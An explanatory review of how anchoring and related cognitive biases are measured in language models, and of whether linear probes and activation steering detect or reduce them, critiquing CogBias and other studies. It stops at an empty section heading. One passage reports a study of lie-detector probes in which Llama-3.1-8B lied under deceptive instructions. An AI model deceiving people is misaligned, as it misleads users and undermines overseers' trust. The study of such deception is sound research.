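# Linear probes and steering against cognitive biases in language models: the evidence on anchoring and related effects

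## What are anchoring, linear probes and steering?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from the answer that logic, probability or the relevant facts support. Psychologists first described such biases in people, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show some of them too, including anchoring. Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number, called the anchor, that should not affect it. Anyone with full access to a model can record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and can change them before the calculation finishes. Linear probes and steering both depend on this access. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these internal numbers to estimate whether, say, the prompt contained an anchor. Steering shifts the numbers in a chosen direction to change the model's output.

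### Anchoring and related biases

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a demonstration in which people estimated percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Raising the anchor by 55 points therefore raised the median estimate by 20 points, a bit more than a third as much. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

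It matters that the number came from a wheel, because numbers in questions often carry information. If a doctor asks whether a disease affects more or less than 80% of old people, a listener can sensibly guess that the disease is common, and moving an estimate towards 80 may be good reasoning. A number that everyone has just watched come up at random gives no such reason to move an estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that anchoring occurs because people start from an initial value and don't adjust far enough away from it. They found the same pattern when nobody supplied a starting value. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. Another saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. A student who multiplies the first few terms and extrapolates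 starts from a larger partial result in the descending version. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little. In a betting experiment by Bar-Hillel, most people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, to a bet on drawing one from a bag that was half red. The seven-draw bet is slightly worse, with a 0.48 chance of winning against 0.50. Tversky and Kahneman's interpretation was that people start from the 90% chance on each draw and don't adjust down far enough.

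For language models, "anchoring" refers only to the effect and doesn't imply that a model starts at a number and adjusts. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark study of biases in models, defines a bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from an answer that can be computed independently. It uses the term for behaviour that resembles human bias, without making any claim about the underlying process.

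Five other biases come up repeatedly in this research. Framing is a change of choice when the same facts are worded differently, for instance "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 patients die". Base-rate neglect is ignoring how common something is. Tversky and Kahneman's participants read an uninformative sketch of a man called Dick and put the probability that he was an engineer at one half, whether engineers made up 70% or 30% of his group. The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. In the textbook case, described in Macmillan's *Judgmental Heuristics*, people judge whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Order bias is a preference that depends on which option comes first. Belief bias, or the content effect, is judging an argument valid because its conclusion is believable,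 or invalid because it is not. For example, people may accept the invalid argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" because they know that roses are flowers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, uses the scores to pick one, appends it to the text and repeats.

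An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. It can have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also describe the part of the architecture that makes steering possible. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back, so each token has a running total, the residual stream. A survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, writes one layer's update as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

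x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Each addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a researcher can add a vector after layer 15 and the remaining layers will process it as if layer 15 had produced it.

Researchers usually take the activation at the last token of the prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains that they do this because, through attention, that token's vector contains information from all the preceding text. An anchor in the first sentence of a prompt can therefore affect this activation.

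### The linear probe

Training a probe takes activations with labels. For a bias, the natural source is a set of paired prompts: two versions of one question that differ only in whether the trigger (an anchor, for example) is present. The researcher runs both versions through the model, saves the activation at one layer, and labels it 1 if the trigger was there and 0 if it was not. Huang and colleagues used between 214 and 3,000 pairs for each family of biases. The probe is then a logistic regression on these vectors:

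p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a vector of weights of the same length. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p is the estimated probability that h came from a prompt with the trigger. The probability p is 0.5 where w·h + b = 0. This boundary is a straight line if h has two dimensions and a flat surface if it has more, which is why the probe is called linear.

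Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the language model stays frozen. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on pairs held back from training, and usually repeats the process at every layer to see where the probe predicts the property best.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The review also explains why researchers prefer simple probes. A flexible classifier can score well by memorising its training examples, and its accuracy then reflects the classifier rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang check for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference tends to be larger for linear probes than for more complex ones.

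In the paired set-up, the label records which prompt the model received, not whether its answer was biased. A probe could in principle reach 100% accuracy on a model whose answers were unaffected by anchors, as long as the anchor left some regular difference in the activations.

### The mean-difference vector and steering

There is an even simpler way to get a direction out of the same activations:

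v = mean(h biased) − mean(h control)

The vector v is the average of the activations from the prompts with the trigger minus the average from the prompts without it. Subject matter and shared wording cancel because both prompts in each pair contain them. Anything that differs consistently between the two versions remains in v, including accidental differences. For example, if the prompt with the trigger is always a sentence longer than its partner, part of v will reflect length.

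Steering uses this vector while the model runs on a new prompt. At a chosen layer the researcher replaces the activation h with

h' = h − αv

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The steering strength α sets the size of the push. Subtracting moves the activation away from the biased condition and adding moves it towards that condition. Work that aims to promote a behaviour generally writes the formula with a plus sign, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) does, but the operation is the same. The researcher also has to choose the layer and the token positions. None of this alters the model's weights, so switching the intervention off restores the original model.

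The standard references for steering date from 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took their vector from a single pair of prompts, for example the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate", and added a multiple of it while the model processed other text. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treated reading a concept from activations and controlling it as parts of one research programme. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise in a vector from one pair. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. They added the averaged vector at every token position after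 the user's prompt. Researchers are still studying this method, for example in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026).

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two entries, and their average across many paired prompts was (3, 1) with an anchor and (1, 1) without one. The difference of the means is (2, 0). Dividing by its length, 2, gives the unit direction (1, 0). The direction's second entry is 0 because the second entry of the activations has the same average in both conditions.

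A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 puts the boundary at a first entry of 2, halfway between the two means. Suppose a new prompt produces the activation (2.5, 0.4). The probe computes 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so it rates the activation as more likely biased than not. Steering with the unit direction and α = 1 changes the activation to (1.5, 0.4). The probe then computes −0.5, and p falls to 0.38.

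The effect of a given α depends on the length of v. If the researcher had used the raw difference (2, 0) with the same α = 1, the activation would have moved to (0.5, 0.4) and p would have dropped to 0.18. Values of α from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies scaled their vectors in the same way.

Steering also shifts activations that need no correction. In the example, an activation of (1, 1) is already at the control average, but steering moves it to (0, 1). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* lists this among the major limitations of contrastive activation addition, because the size of the shift does not depend on how much of the behaviour is already present. Zou and colleagues describe an alternative called projection, which removes an activation's component along v. Projection would move (2.5, 0.4) to (0, 0.4) and leave (0, 1) unchanged. But it also overshoots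 in this example, because it sets the first entry of every activation to 0, while the unbiased average is 1.

### What a probe can show and what steering can show

Steering moved the activation along the direction that the probe measures, so the probe's output had to fall from 0.62 to 0.38. This drop doesn't show whether the model's answer changed. If the later layers compute their estimate from the second entry alone, the answer stays the same, even though the probe is just as accurate and its output falls just as much. If they use the first entry, the same steering does change the answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to let the steered model finish and compare its answer with the unsteered one.

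A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from a model's activations, and causal if changing it changes the model's output. A property can be decodable without being causal, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. The experiments in his review had mixed results. In one, researchers used a probe to adjust a model's activations and improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, which suggests that the model was using the information the probe decoded. In another, removing grammatical properties that probes could decode accurately did not always hurt the model's performance much. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat probing as a way to shortlist places to intervene.

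Zou and colleagues describe experiments that give stronger evidence than prediction from activations, which establishes only a correlation. Stimulating or suppressing the activity and observing the output tests whether the activity causes the behaviour. Removing the activity shows whether the behaviour needs it, and putting it back shows whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Zou and colleagues also caution that a direction that works well for reading activations may not work for controlling the output.

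This is partly because the two methods can produce different directions. In the example above, w and v both point along the first entry only because of the numbers chosen. Training picks w to separate the two sets of activations as cleanly as possible, while v is the difference between their averages. When entries vary together, w and v can point in noticeably different directions. Huang and colleagues use the probe for evaluation and the mean difference for steering, so their probe accuracy does not directly measure the vector they steer with.

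Steering may lead a model to give fewer biased answers even if the chosen direction does not represent the bias, because a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb the model's output. Researchers usually check for this with a random-direction control, in which they steer with a random vector of the same length and measure how much of the effect remains.

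## How is anchoring measured in language models, and how strong is it?

Researchers measure anchoring by asking a model the same question at least twice and changing or removing the number that comes before it. They commonly compare either a low anchor with a high one, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, or a prompt that contains an anchor with a control that doesn't. The low and high prompts are identical except for the number. Only a control shows what the model would have answered without an anchor, but the anchored prompt is usually longer and often contains an extra question, and these differences could also change the answer.

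### The anchoring index

The usual summary of a low–high pair is the anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 work on people:

index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a model answers 22 after an anchor of 15 and, in a fresh conversation, 34 after an anchor of 49. The answers are 12 apart and the anchors are 34 apart, so the anchoring index is 12/34, or about 0.35. An index of 0 means the answers didn't move, and an index of 1 means they moved as far as the anchors did. A negative index means they moved in the opposite direction. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment has an index of 20/55, or about 0.36.

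The index measures sensitivity to the anchor, not accuracy. If the true answer in the example is 80, both answers are badly wrong, and a model that answers 12 both times still gets a perfect index of 0. The index also doesn't separate the effects of the two anchors. If the model answers 22 with no anchor, the low anchor had no effect and the high one accounts for the whole 12-point difference. Finally, the index is unstable when the anchors are close together. With anchors of 15 and 19, answers only 3 points apart, such as 22 and 25, give an index of 0.75.

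*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) replaces each number in the formula with its natural logarithm for quantities with no upper limit, such as populations or distances. Doubling an answer then counts as the same size of change as halving it. The paper's anchors are the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, so for a true value of 300 they are 450 and 200. Answers of 330 and 270 would give ln(330/270) / ln(450/200), which is 0.20/0.81, or about 0.25.

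### Shifts in probability

A single written answer is a coarse measure of anchoring, because an anchor can shift the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers without changing the one it writes. A researcher who can read those probabilities can detect the shift.

A study that always takes the model's most probable output (temperature 0) can miss anchoring. Suppose the only possible answers are 20, 40 and 60. After a low anchor, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after a high anchor, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. The expected value, which is the sum of each answer times its probability, is 30 after the low anchor and 36 after the high one, a shift of 6 points. But 20 is the most probable answer both times, so the study would record no anchoring.

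A log-probability shift measures the change in a single answer's probability on a log scale. For the answer 60, the shift is ln 0.25 − ln 0.10, or about 0.92, so 60 became e^0.92, or about 2.5, times as likely. This shows which answers became more or less likely, but it is less useful as an overall summary because an average over many answers does not show the direction of the change.

### Six small open models

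*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) applied these measures to six open models, all small and old by current standards. The prompts adapted the wheel-of-fortune experiment to five new questions, each about the percentage of countries in the United Nations that belong to one group: Asian, South American, English-speaking, EU or French-speaking. Every model received every question with anchors of 10 and 65, and again with another pair 55 points apart, such as 30 and 85.

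Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of each of the 101 answers from "0%" to "100%", rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and took the expected value, so the models did not write answers freely. The high anchor raised the expected value in 58 of the 60 comparisons, and both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B. The table gives the spread over each model's ten comparisons, in percentage points. The last column is the average divided by 55, which puts it on the scale of the anchoring index.

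| Model | Smallest shift | Largest shift | Average shift | Average / 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 5.6 | 0.10 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.3 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 13.2 | 29.2 | 21.4 | 0.39 |
| Llama-2-7B | −5.9 | 53.3 | 22.4 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2B | 11.6 | 35.7 | 24.3 | 0.44 |

The direction of the effect is very consistent in these models, but its size varies a lot. The measurements probably also cover more than one kind of behaviour. After a high anchor, Llama-2-7B's expected value was within six points of the anchor in all ten comparisons, which looks more like repeating the number than estimating. GPT-2's expected values were all between 37 and 59, whatever the question and the anchor, and a model that spread its probability evenly over the 101 possible answers would have an expected value of 50. When asked what percentage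 of UN members are in the EU (27 of 193, or 14%), GPT-2 had an expected value of 48 after an anchor of 10 and 53 after an anchor of 65. The small shift is little evidence of resistance to anchors, because the model barely responded to the question itself.

For the anchors 10 and 65, Valencia-Clavijo reports a median shift of 7.2 points, against 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. To get this figure, Valencia-Clavijo takes each model's median expected value over the five questions after each anchor, subtracts one median from the other, and takes the median of the six models' differences. Four of those differences are between 5 and 9 points and two are above 28, so the median falls in the lower group. The mean of the thirty individual shifts (six models, five questions each) is 14.1 points. Anchoring in these models was therefore about a third as strong as in the human experiment by the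 median, or about 70% as strong by the mean. Valencia-Clavijo treats the comparison as historical context only, because the human figure comes from many people answering one question.

These summaries omit the question about African countries because it comes from a famous experiment that may be in the models' training data. Valencia-Clavijo ran that question separately as a check. Llama-2-7B's expected value rose from 0.1 to 63.0, a larger change than the difference between the anchors, and GPT-2's rose by 5 points.

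The study's significance tests are hard to use. They compare the raw log-probabilities of the 101 answers under the two anchors. Phi-2's shift of 1.5 points was significant at p < 0.01, while Llama-2-7B's shift of 53 points was not significant even at p < 0.10. This can happen because the test gives a very improbable answer the same weight as a likely one. If an anchor makes all 101 answers more likely by the same factor, the raw log-probabilities also rise but the expected value does not change. Valencia-Clavijo cautions that the 101 values come from the same model evaluations and are not independent observations.

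A similar problem affects the study's attribution measure, which removes parts of the prompt in every combination to estimate how much the anchor text contributes. GPT-Neo-125M moved towards the higher anchor in all ten comparisons, yet in eight of them the high anchor's measured contribution was smaller than the low anchor's. The measure gives all 101 answers equal weight, so it mostly reflects whether the anchor makes any numerical answer more likely. The paper's combined sensitivity score adds this measure to the behavioural shift, and GPT-Neo-125M scores below zero. The table above is easier to interpret as a ranking of how strongly the models anchor.

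### Confidence

Part of the variation between models and questions may come from how sure the model already is. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that anchoring in numerical estimates depends on confidence and on post-training, the instruction and preference training that follows initial training on text. According to the summary of their work in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, but models with low confidence remain susceptible even when their answers are accurate.

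Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose an anchor multiplies the odds of a rival answer by e, about 2.7. If the model is split evenly between its own answer and the rival, the rival's probability rises from 50% to 73%. If the model is 95% sure of its own answer, the rival's probability rises from 5% to only about 13%, and the written answer doesn't change. This is true even if the model's own answer is wrong, so a low anchoring index is not good evidence that a model knows the subject. Questions about obscure facts will also tend to produce more anchoring than questions about familiar ones, even with the same model.

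### 2,430 versions of one experiment

The choice of questions is one of many a researcher makes. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, varied six of these choices: nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families, three system-prompt conditions (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none), three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five estimation questions, and two rules for outliers (keep or drop them). Crossing all six gave 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, and Vaccaro computed an anchoring index for each.

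The indices ran from below 0 to above 1, compared with a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 in human studies. A researcher who ran only one of these versions could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or a reversed effect, and each version would look like a reasonable experiment. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could even pick three models from different families that all agree and present the agreement as a robustness check.

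The demonstration is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the strength of anchoring, including the averages in the table above, which rest on five questions with near-identical structure. It doesn't show that anchoring in language models is an artefact, and Vaccaro explicitly makes no claim about whether the effect is real. Some of the spread is presumably genuine, because models differ and a model can know the answer to one question and not another, so nobody should expect the same index for all of them. Noise will also widen the range of any set of 2,430 estimates. But the choice of outlier rule or system-prompt persona can change the conclusion too, and few theories of anchoring would give a reason to prefer one setting over another.

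Vaccaro proposes that researchers register their models, prompts and exclusion rules before collecting data, or register a whole grid of specifications and report the results for all of them. If rewording a prompt can move the index by several tenths, a steering vector that lowers it by a tenth on one prompt template has not clearly achieved more than rewording the template would.

### The CogBias benchmark

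CogBias covers much more than anchoring. Huang and colleagues group biases into four families and take one existing dataset for each:

- **Judgment** covers errors in probability assessment and decisions. The dataset is Malberg30k, a set of 30,000 tests set in management scenarios.
- **Information Processing** covers cases where the form of information changes the answer. In the dataset, CoBBLEr, a model picks the better of two AI-written responses, once in each order.
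- **Social** covers biased use of evidence and prior beliefs. The dataset is BBQ, whose questions describe people from different social groups, often without enough information to answer.
- **Response** covers habits that Huang and colleagues attribute to the training of language models, such as favouring the first option. The dataset is BiasMonkey, which consists of survey questions.

They ran three models at temperature 0 with the datasets' own prompts, before any steering. One was GPT-4o-mini, a proprietary OpenAI model from July 2024, and the other two were open models with about 70 billion parameters each.

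| Family | What the number measures | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Average shift from control to trigger prompt, in points | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Information Processing | Choices that depend on order | 30.0% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Social | Ambiguous questions where the model correctly says it can't tell | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response | Choices of the first option (chance is 36.8%) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

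These rows are on different scales, and a high number is good in the Social row but bad in the Information Processing and Response rows. Accuracy on the Social questions was 83%, but the other 17% of answers were not necessarily stereotyped. Huang and colleagues measure stereotyping by subtracting anti-stereotyped answers from stereotyped ones, and find a bias close to zero.

The order effects are large, but they come from 100 items, so the gap between Llama's 56% and Qwen's 66% could easily be chance. The Information Processing row measures only position bias in a model acting as a judge, which the paper's introduction distinguishes from cognitive bias. The benchmark's taxonomy also places framing under Information Processing, but the framing tests are in Malberg30k and therefore count towards Judgment.

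Anchoring is one of 30 bias types in the Judgment family. Huang and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of each type, so 100 of the 3,000 pairs behind the Judgment row test anchoring. In each pair the model chooses one of 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with and without the trigger. An instance counts as biased if the answer shifts by more than ten points, which on this scale means at least two options. Over the three models, 19.8% of instances met this criterion. (The bias score in the steering experiments has a different baseline.)

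The average shifts in the table are hard to interpret because shifts in opposite directions cancel. This is almost certainly a problem for anchoring. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes the anchor in these tests as a reference point meant to push allocations up, but an anchor below the model's control answer should pull the answer down, so a model that followed every anchor closely could have an average shift near zero. The other 29 types make up 97% of the pairs, so neither the −7.7 for Llama nor the 19.8% overall is an estimate of anchoring.

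### When is a shift an error?

In one sample Judgment prompt from the CogBias paper, the model plays a marketing manager and estimates the chance that a company's planned launch of environmentally friendly cleaning products will succeed. The version with the trigger adds that a competitor recently launched a similar line successfully and increased its market share by 25%. The benchmark counts the answer as biased if it changes by two options.

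But a competitor's success is evidence about demand. Suppose such a product succeeds 80% of the time if customers want it and 20% if they don't, and that the two cases are equally likely at the start. The chance of success is then 50%. After one success by a competitor, Bayes' rule raises the probability that customers want the product from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance of success for the new launch becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A model that did this calculation correctly would move from the 50% option to the 70% option, and CogBias would count the change as a bias. Under other assumptions the estimate should fall, since a rival that has just gained market share may have taken the customers.

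A model that changes its answer a lot after reading a single anecdote may well be overweighting weak evidence. The benchmark can't show this, because it has no standard for how far the answer should move, and the prompt doesn't contain enough information to work one out. Huang and colleagues list computable correct answers as one of their design principles, but for the Judgment family they define accuracy as agreement with the model's own control answer, so any change in response to new information counts as an error.

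The actual anchoring tests in Malberg30k are better, but they have a version of the same problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a marketing manager at a telecommunications company has to allocate a budget to promote a new service package. The control prompt asks for an allocation level. The anchored prompt first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The 87 came from the software that generates the tests, but this isn't stated in the prompt, so the model can reasonably take the number as a hint, as a listener can with a doctor's question about 80% of old people. The template also forbids any other numbers in the scenario, so even a faint hint should have a large effect on the answer.

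Malberg and colleagues score each test by measuring how far each of the two answers lies from a reference value, then dividing the difference between these distances by the larger one. If the reference is an anchor of 80, and the answers are 40 without the anchor and 60 with it, the score is (40 − 20)/40 = 0.5. Unlike the raw change in the answer, this score shows whether the answer moved towards the anchor. But it can't show whether the model was swayed by an arbitrary number or reasonably used the number as a hint.

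A shift toward the anchor counts as an error only if the prompt states that the number comes from a random source, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, so that it can't be taken as a hint. Even careful replications don't always do this. Three of Valencia-Clavijo's five questions mention a spinner, a wheel or a game, but the other two refer only to a number that the model "received" or "just saw". Asking about facts with a known answer, and using one anchor above it and one below, also helps researchers distinguish a pull toward the anchor from a correction toward the true answer.

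Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tried to remove the informative part of a different cue, other people's preferences. They described two currencies of equal value and asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B to choose between a lottery that paid in either currency and a safe amount in one of them. In the first study, the prompt reported that people preferred, for instance, 11 units of one currency to 12 of the other. The models favoured the popular currency, which might be sensible if people had some unstated reason for preferring it. In the second study, the prompt reported that people preferred 12 units of one currency to 11 of the other. Because the currencies were equal in value, this choice revealed no preference for either currency, yet both models still favoured the one people had picked. This is decent evidence that models follow cues further than the cues justify,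 but it isn't conclusive, because the second prompt still said that people tend to treat the two currencies differently.

Jhang asks current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50 factual questions, 30 of them from the set behind *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025). Each question appears once without an anchor, then with a high and a low anchor presented as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and again with the same two numbers presented as figures from a reliable reference source. This gives each question a log index for each source, and the difference between the two measures how much the model takes the source into account. The design also makes it possible to tell which shifts are mistakes. Any index clearly above zero for the random-number generator is anchoring, whereas a high index for the reliable source can be good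 reasoning if the model is unsure of the answer, as can an index of zero if it knows the answer.

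## Can a linear probe find a bias, and what does it detect?

Linear probes can distinguish the two kinds of prompt in the CogBias experiments almost perfectly. The prompts are labeled by the advice they give the model, so the probes' accuracy is better evidence that models encode this advice than for Huang and colleagues' interpretation, that models encode cognitive biases as directions in their activations. Other researchers have trained probes to predict what the model did instead of what it read, and those probes clearly beat chance but are much less accurate.

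### Training the probes

Huang and colleagues probed the two open models in their benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have 80 layers each. They took activations at the final token of each prompt, before the model began its answer, and trained a separate probe for every layer, bias family and model, for a total of 640 probes per prompt design. They trained each probe on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the other 20%, keeping both prompts of a pair on the same side of the split.

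Testing on new pairs is essential because each activation in these models has 8,192 entries, while even the largest family, with 3,000 pairs, provides only 4,800 training activations. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can fit almost any assignment of labels, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training pairs is not evidence that it has found a bias.

As a further check, Huang and colleagues retrained the probe 50 times, shuffling the labels each time. Average accuracy was between 48.7% and 50.5% with shuffled labels, compared with 100% with the real ones. They report p < 0.001 for every family and model. Counting how many of 50 shuffles match the real accuracy can't give a p-value below 1/51, or about 0.02, but the gap is too large for luck to be a serious explanation.

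Still, this permutation test rules out very little. It shows that the activations differ systematically between the two sets of prompts, but any systematic difference in the prompts, even an extra sentence, can produce this result. The results above come from a prompt design that Huang and colleagues later rejected.

### The original design

In the original design, the biased prompt was an ordinary test question, and the control prompt was the same question with a debiasing instruction in front of it. For Judgment questions, the instruction was to "base your decision only on the objective facts". In the example Huang and colleagues give, a supply chain manager estimates how likely a company's new diagnostic equipment is to fail, after reading that another company's tool recently failed. The anecdote that triggers the bias appears in both prompts, so they differ only in the instruction.

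The probes were more than 99% accurate even at layer 0, the first of the 80. Huang and colleagues concluded that they were detecting the instruction, for three reasons:

- Accuracy was nearly perfect from the start, whereas a real representation of bias should become clearer with depth.
- All 30 types of Judgment bias reached 100%, although biases as different as framing and sunk cost should not be equally easy to detect.
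- Probes trained on one model failed on the other.

Layer 0 must include one round of attention, although the paper describes it as having only token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token). Both prompts end with the same token, so a probe on that token's embedding alone could not beat 50%. One attention block is evidently enough to carry a trace of the instruction to the end of the prompt. The paper's diagnosis is more convincing because so little processing has happened by then.

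### The redesign

In the redesign, both prompts open with a block of "Reasoning Guidance" that mentions a mental shortcut, then ask the same question. The blocks differ only in whether they favor the shortcut or caution against it. For Judgment, one version says that "these heuristics typically provide efficient and reasonable answers", and the other says that they "can sometimes lead to systematic errors". For Response, one version suggests that items listed first "may deserve closer consideration", and the other warns that order "does not reliably indicate option quality". Huang and colleagues also matched the number of tokens in the two blocks, so a probe can't tell the prompts apart by length.

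The table shows accuracy averaged over all 80 layers, with the best layer for the redesign in the last two columns.

| Family | Original, Llama | Original, Qwen | Redesign, Llama | Redesign, Qwen | Best layer, Llama | Best layer, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.82% | 99.82% | 40 | 40 |
| Information Processing | 99.40% | 99.75% | 98.43% | 97.91% | 28 | 40 |
| Social | 99.73% | 99.56% | 93.83% | 93.91% | 2 | 79 |
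| Response | 99.91% | 99.94% | 99.59% | 98.80% | 40 | 79 |

Averaged over the two models, the redesign gives 99.8% for Judgment, 98.2% for Information Processing, 93.9% for Social and 99.2% for Response. At the best layer, every probe reaches 100% except Llama's Social probe, which reaches 98.6%.

Huang and colleagues argue that this accuracy "cannot be attributed to instruction detection", because both prompts now contain an instruction. This does rule out detecting the mere presence of an instruction, but the probe can still succeed by detecting which instruction the prompt contains.

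### Is the probe reading the bias or the advice?

In all four families, the warning version of the printed guidance contains "not reliably" and the other version doesn't, so a text search for those two words would classify the printed examples perfectly.

The Information Processing prompts also don't match the bias under test, which is a preference for one position. Their guidance is about vivid events that come easily to mind, but the question that follows asks the model to choose between two AI-written responses. Even the version meant to encourage the shortcut includes a warning against it, that vivid events feel more likely "than they actually are". A probe that separates these two texts reaches 98%, but it's hard to see how it could be measuring order bias.

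The redesign also shows the three signs that led Huang and colleagues to reject the original. The most important is the lack of a rise in accuracy with depth. Judgment accuracy averages 99.82% over 80 layers, so the shortfalls from 100% add up to about 14 percentage points (0.18 × 80). Even if a single layer accounted for all of that, it would still be about 86% accurate. Huang and colleagues do report significantly higher accuracy in middle and late layers than in early ones, but for Judgment the difference has to be tiny. The Information Processing averages are low enough that two or three layers could be at chance, so accuracy could rise over the first few layers and then stay flat. Llama's Social probe is most accurate at layer 2 and less accurate on average in later layers, the opposite of what they expected from a real representation.

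At layer 40, the probe classifies Judgment biases in the test set with 100% accuracy, so its accuracy doesn't differ between types of Judgment bias. The paper also reports that probes fail to transfer between models.

Huang and colleagues support the redesign by comparing the directions found at different layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the original design, the average similarity between different layers was 0.18 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen, which they call high. In the redesign, similarity between distant layers was below 0.3, which they call low. These figures don't show a fall, since the original averages were already below 0.3. Even a fall could reflect the model re-encoding the wording of an instruction from layer to layer.

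There is a more general way to see the problem. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied probes that researchers train on honest and deceptive instructions and then use as lie detectors. If half the prompts carry each instruction, the label "this prompt asked for a lie" matches the label "the model lied" in this share of cases:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

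In one of Jayabahu's set-ups, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of the relevant trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the instruction matched the model's behaviour in 78.5% of them. The same formula works for bias. Suppose a model gives biased answers to 60% of questions when the guidance encourages the shortcut and to 40% when the guidance warns against it. The guidance and bias labels then agree in ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 60%, of cases. A probe that identified the guidance perfectly would be only 60% accurate at identifying biased answers, and vice versa.

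A probe that scores 99.8% on the guidance label can be detecting biased answers only if the guidance almost completely determines whether the answer is biased. That seems very unlikely, because in the behavioural part of CogBias, a debiasing instruction with different wording lowered accuracy on Judgment questions by only 4.4 points.

Jayabahu also tested probes on responses that contained no lies. A model received an honest or a deceptive instruction about a secret value, and Jayabahu then inserted a fixed response that didn't state any value. Probes on the activations over that response still separated the two instructions with an AUC between 0.989 and 1.000. (The AUC is the chance that a random example from one class scores higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

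The CogBias direction could still be useful. A direction that separates "trust this shortcut" from "distrust it" might be good for steering if the model's answers depend on that direction, but probe accuracy can't show that they do.

### Following the probe through an answer

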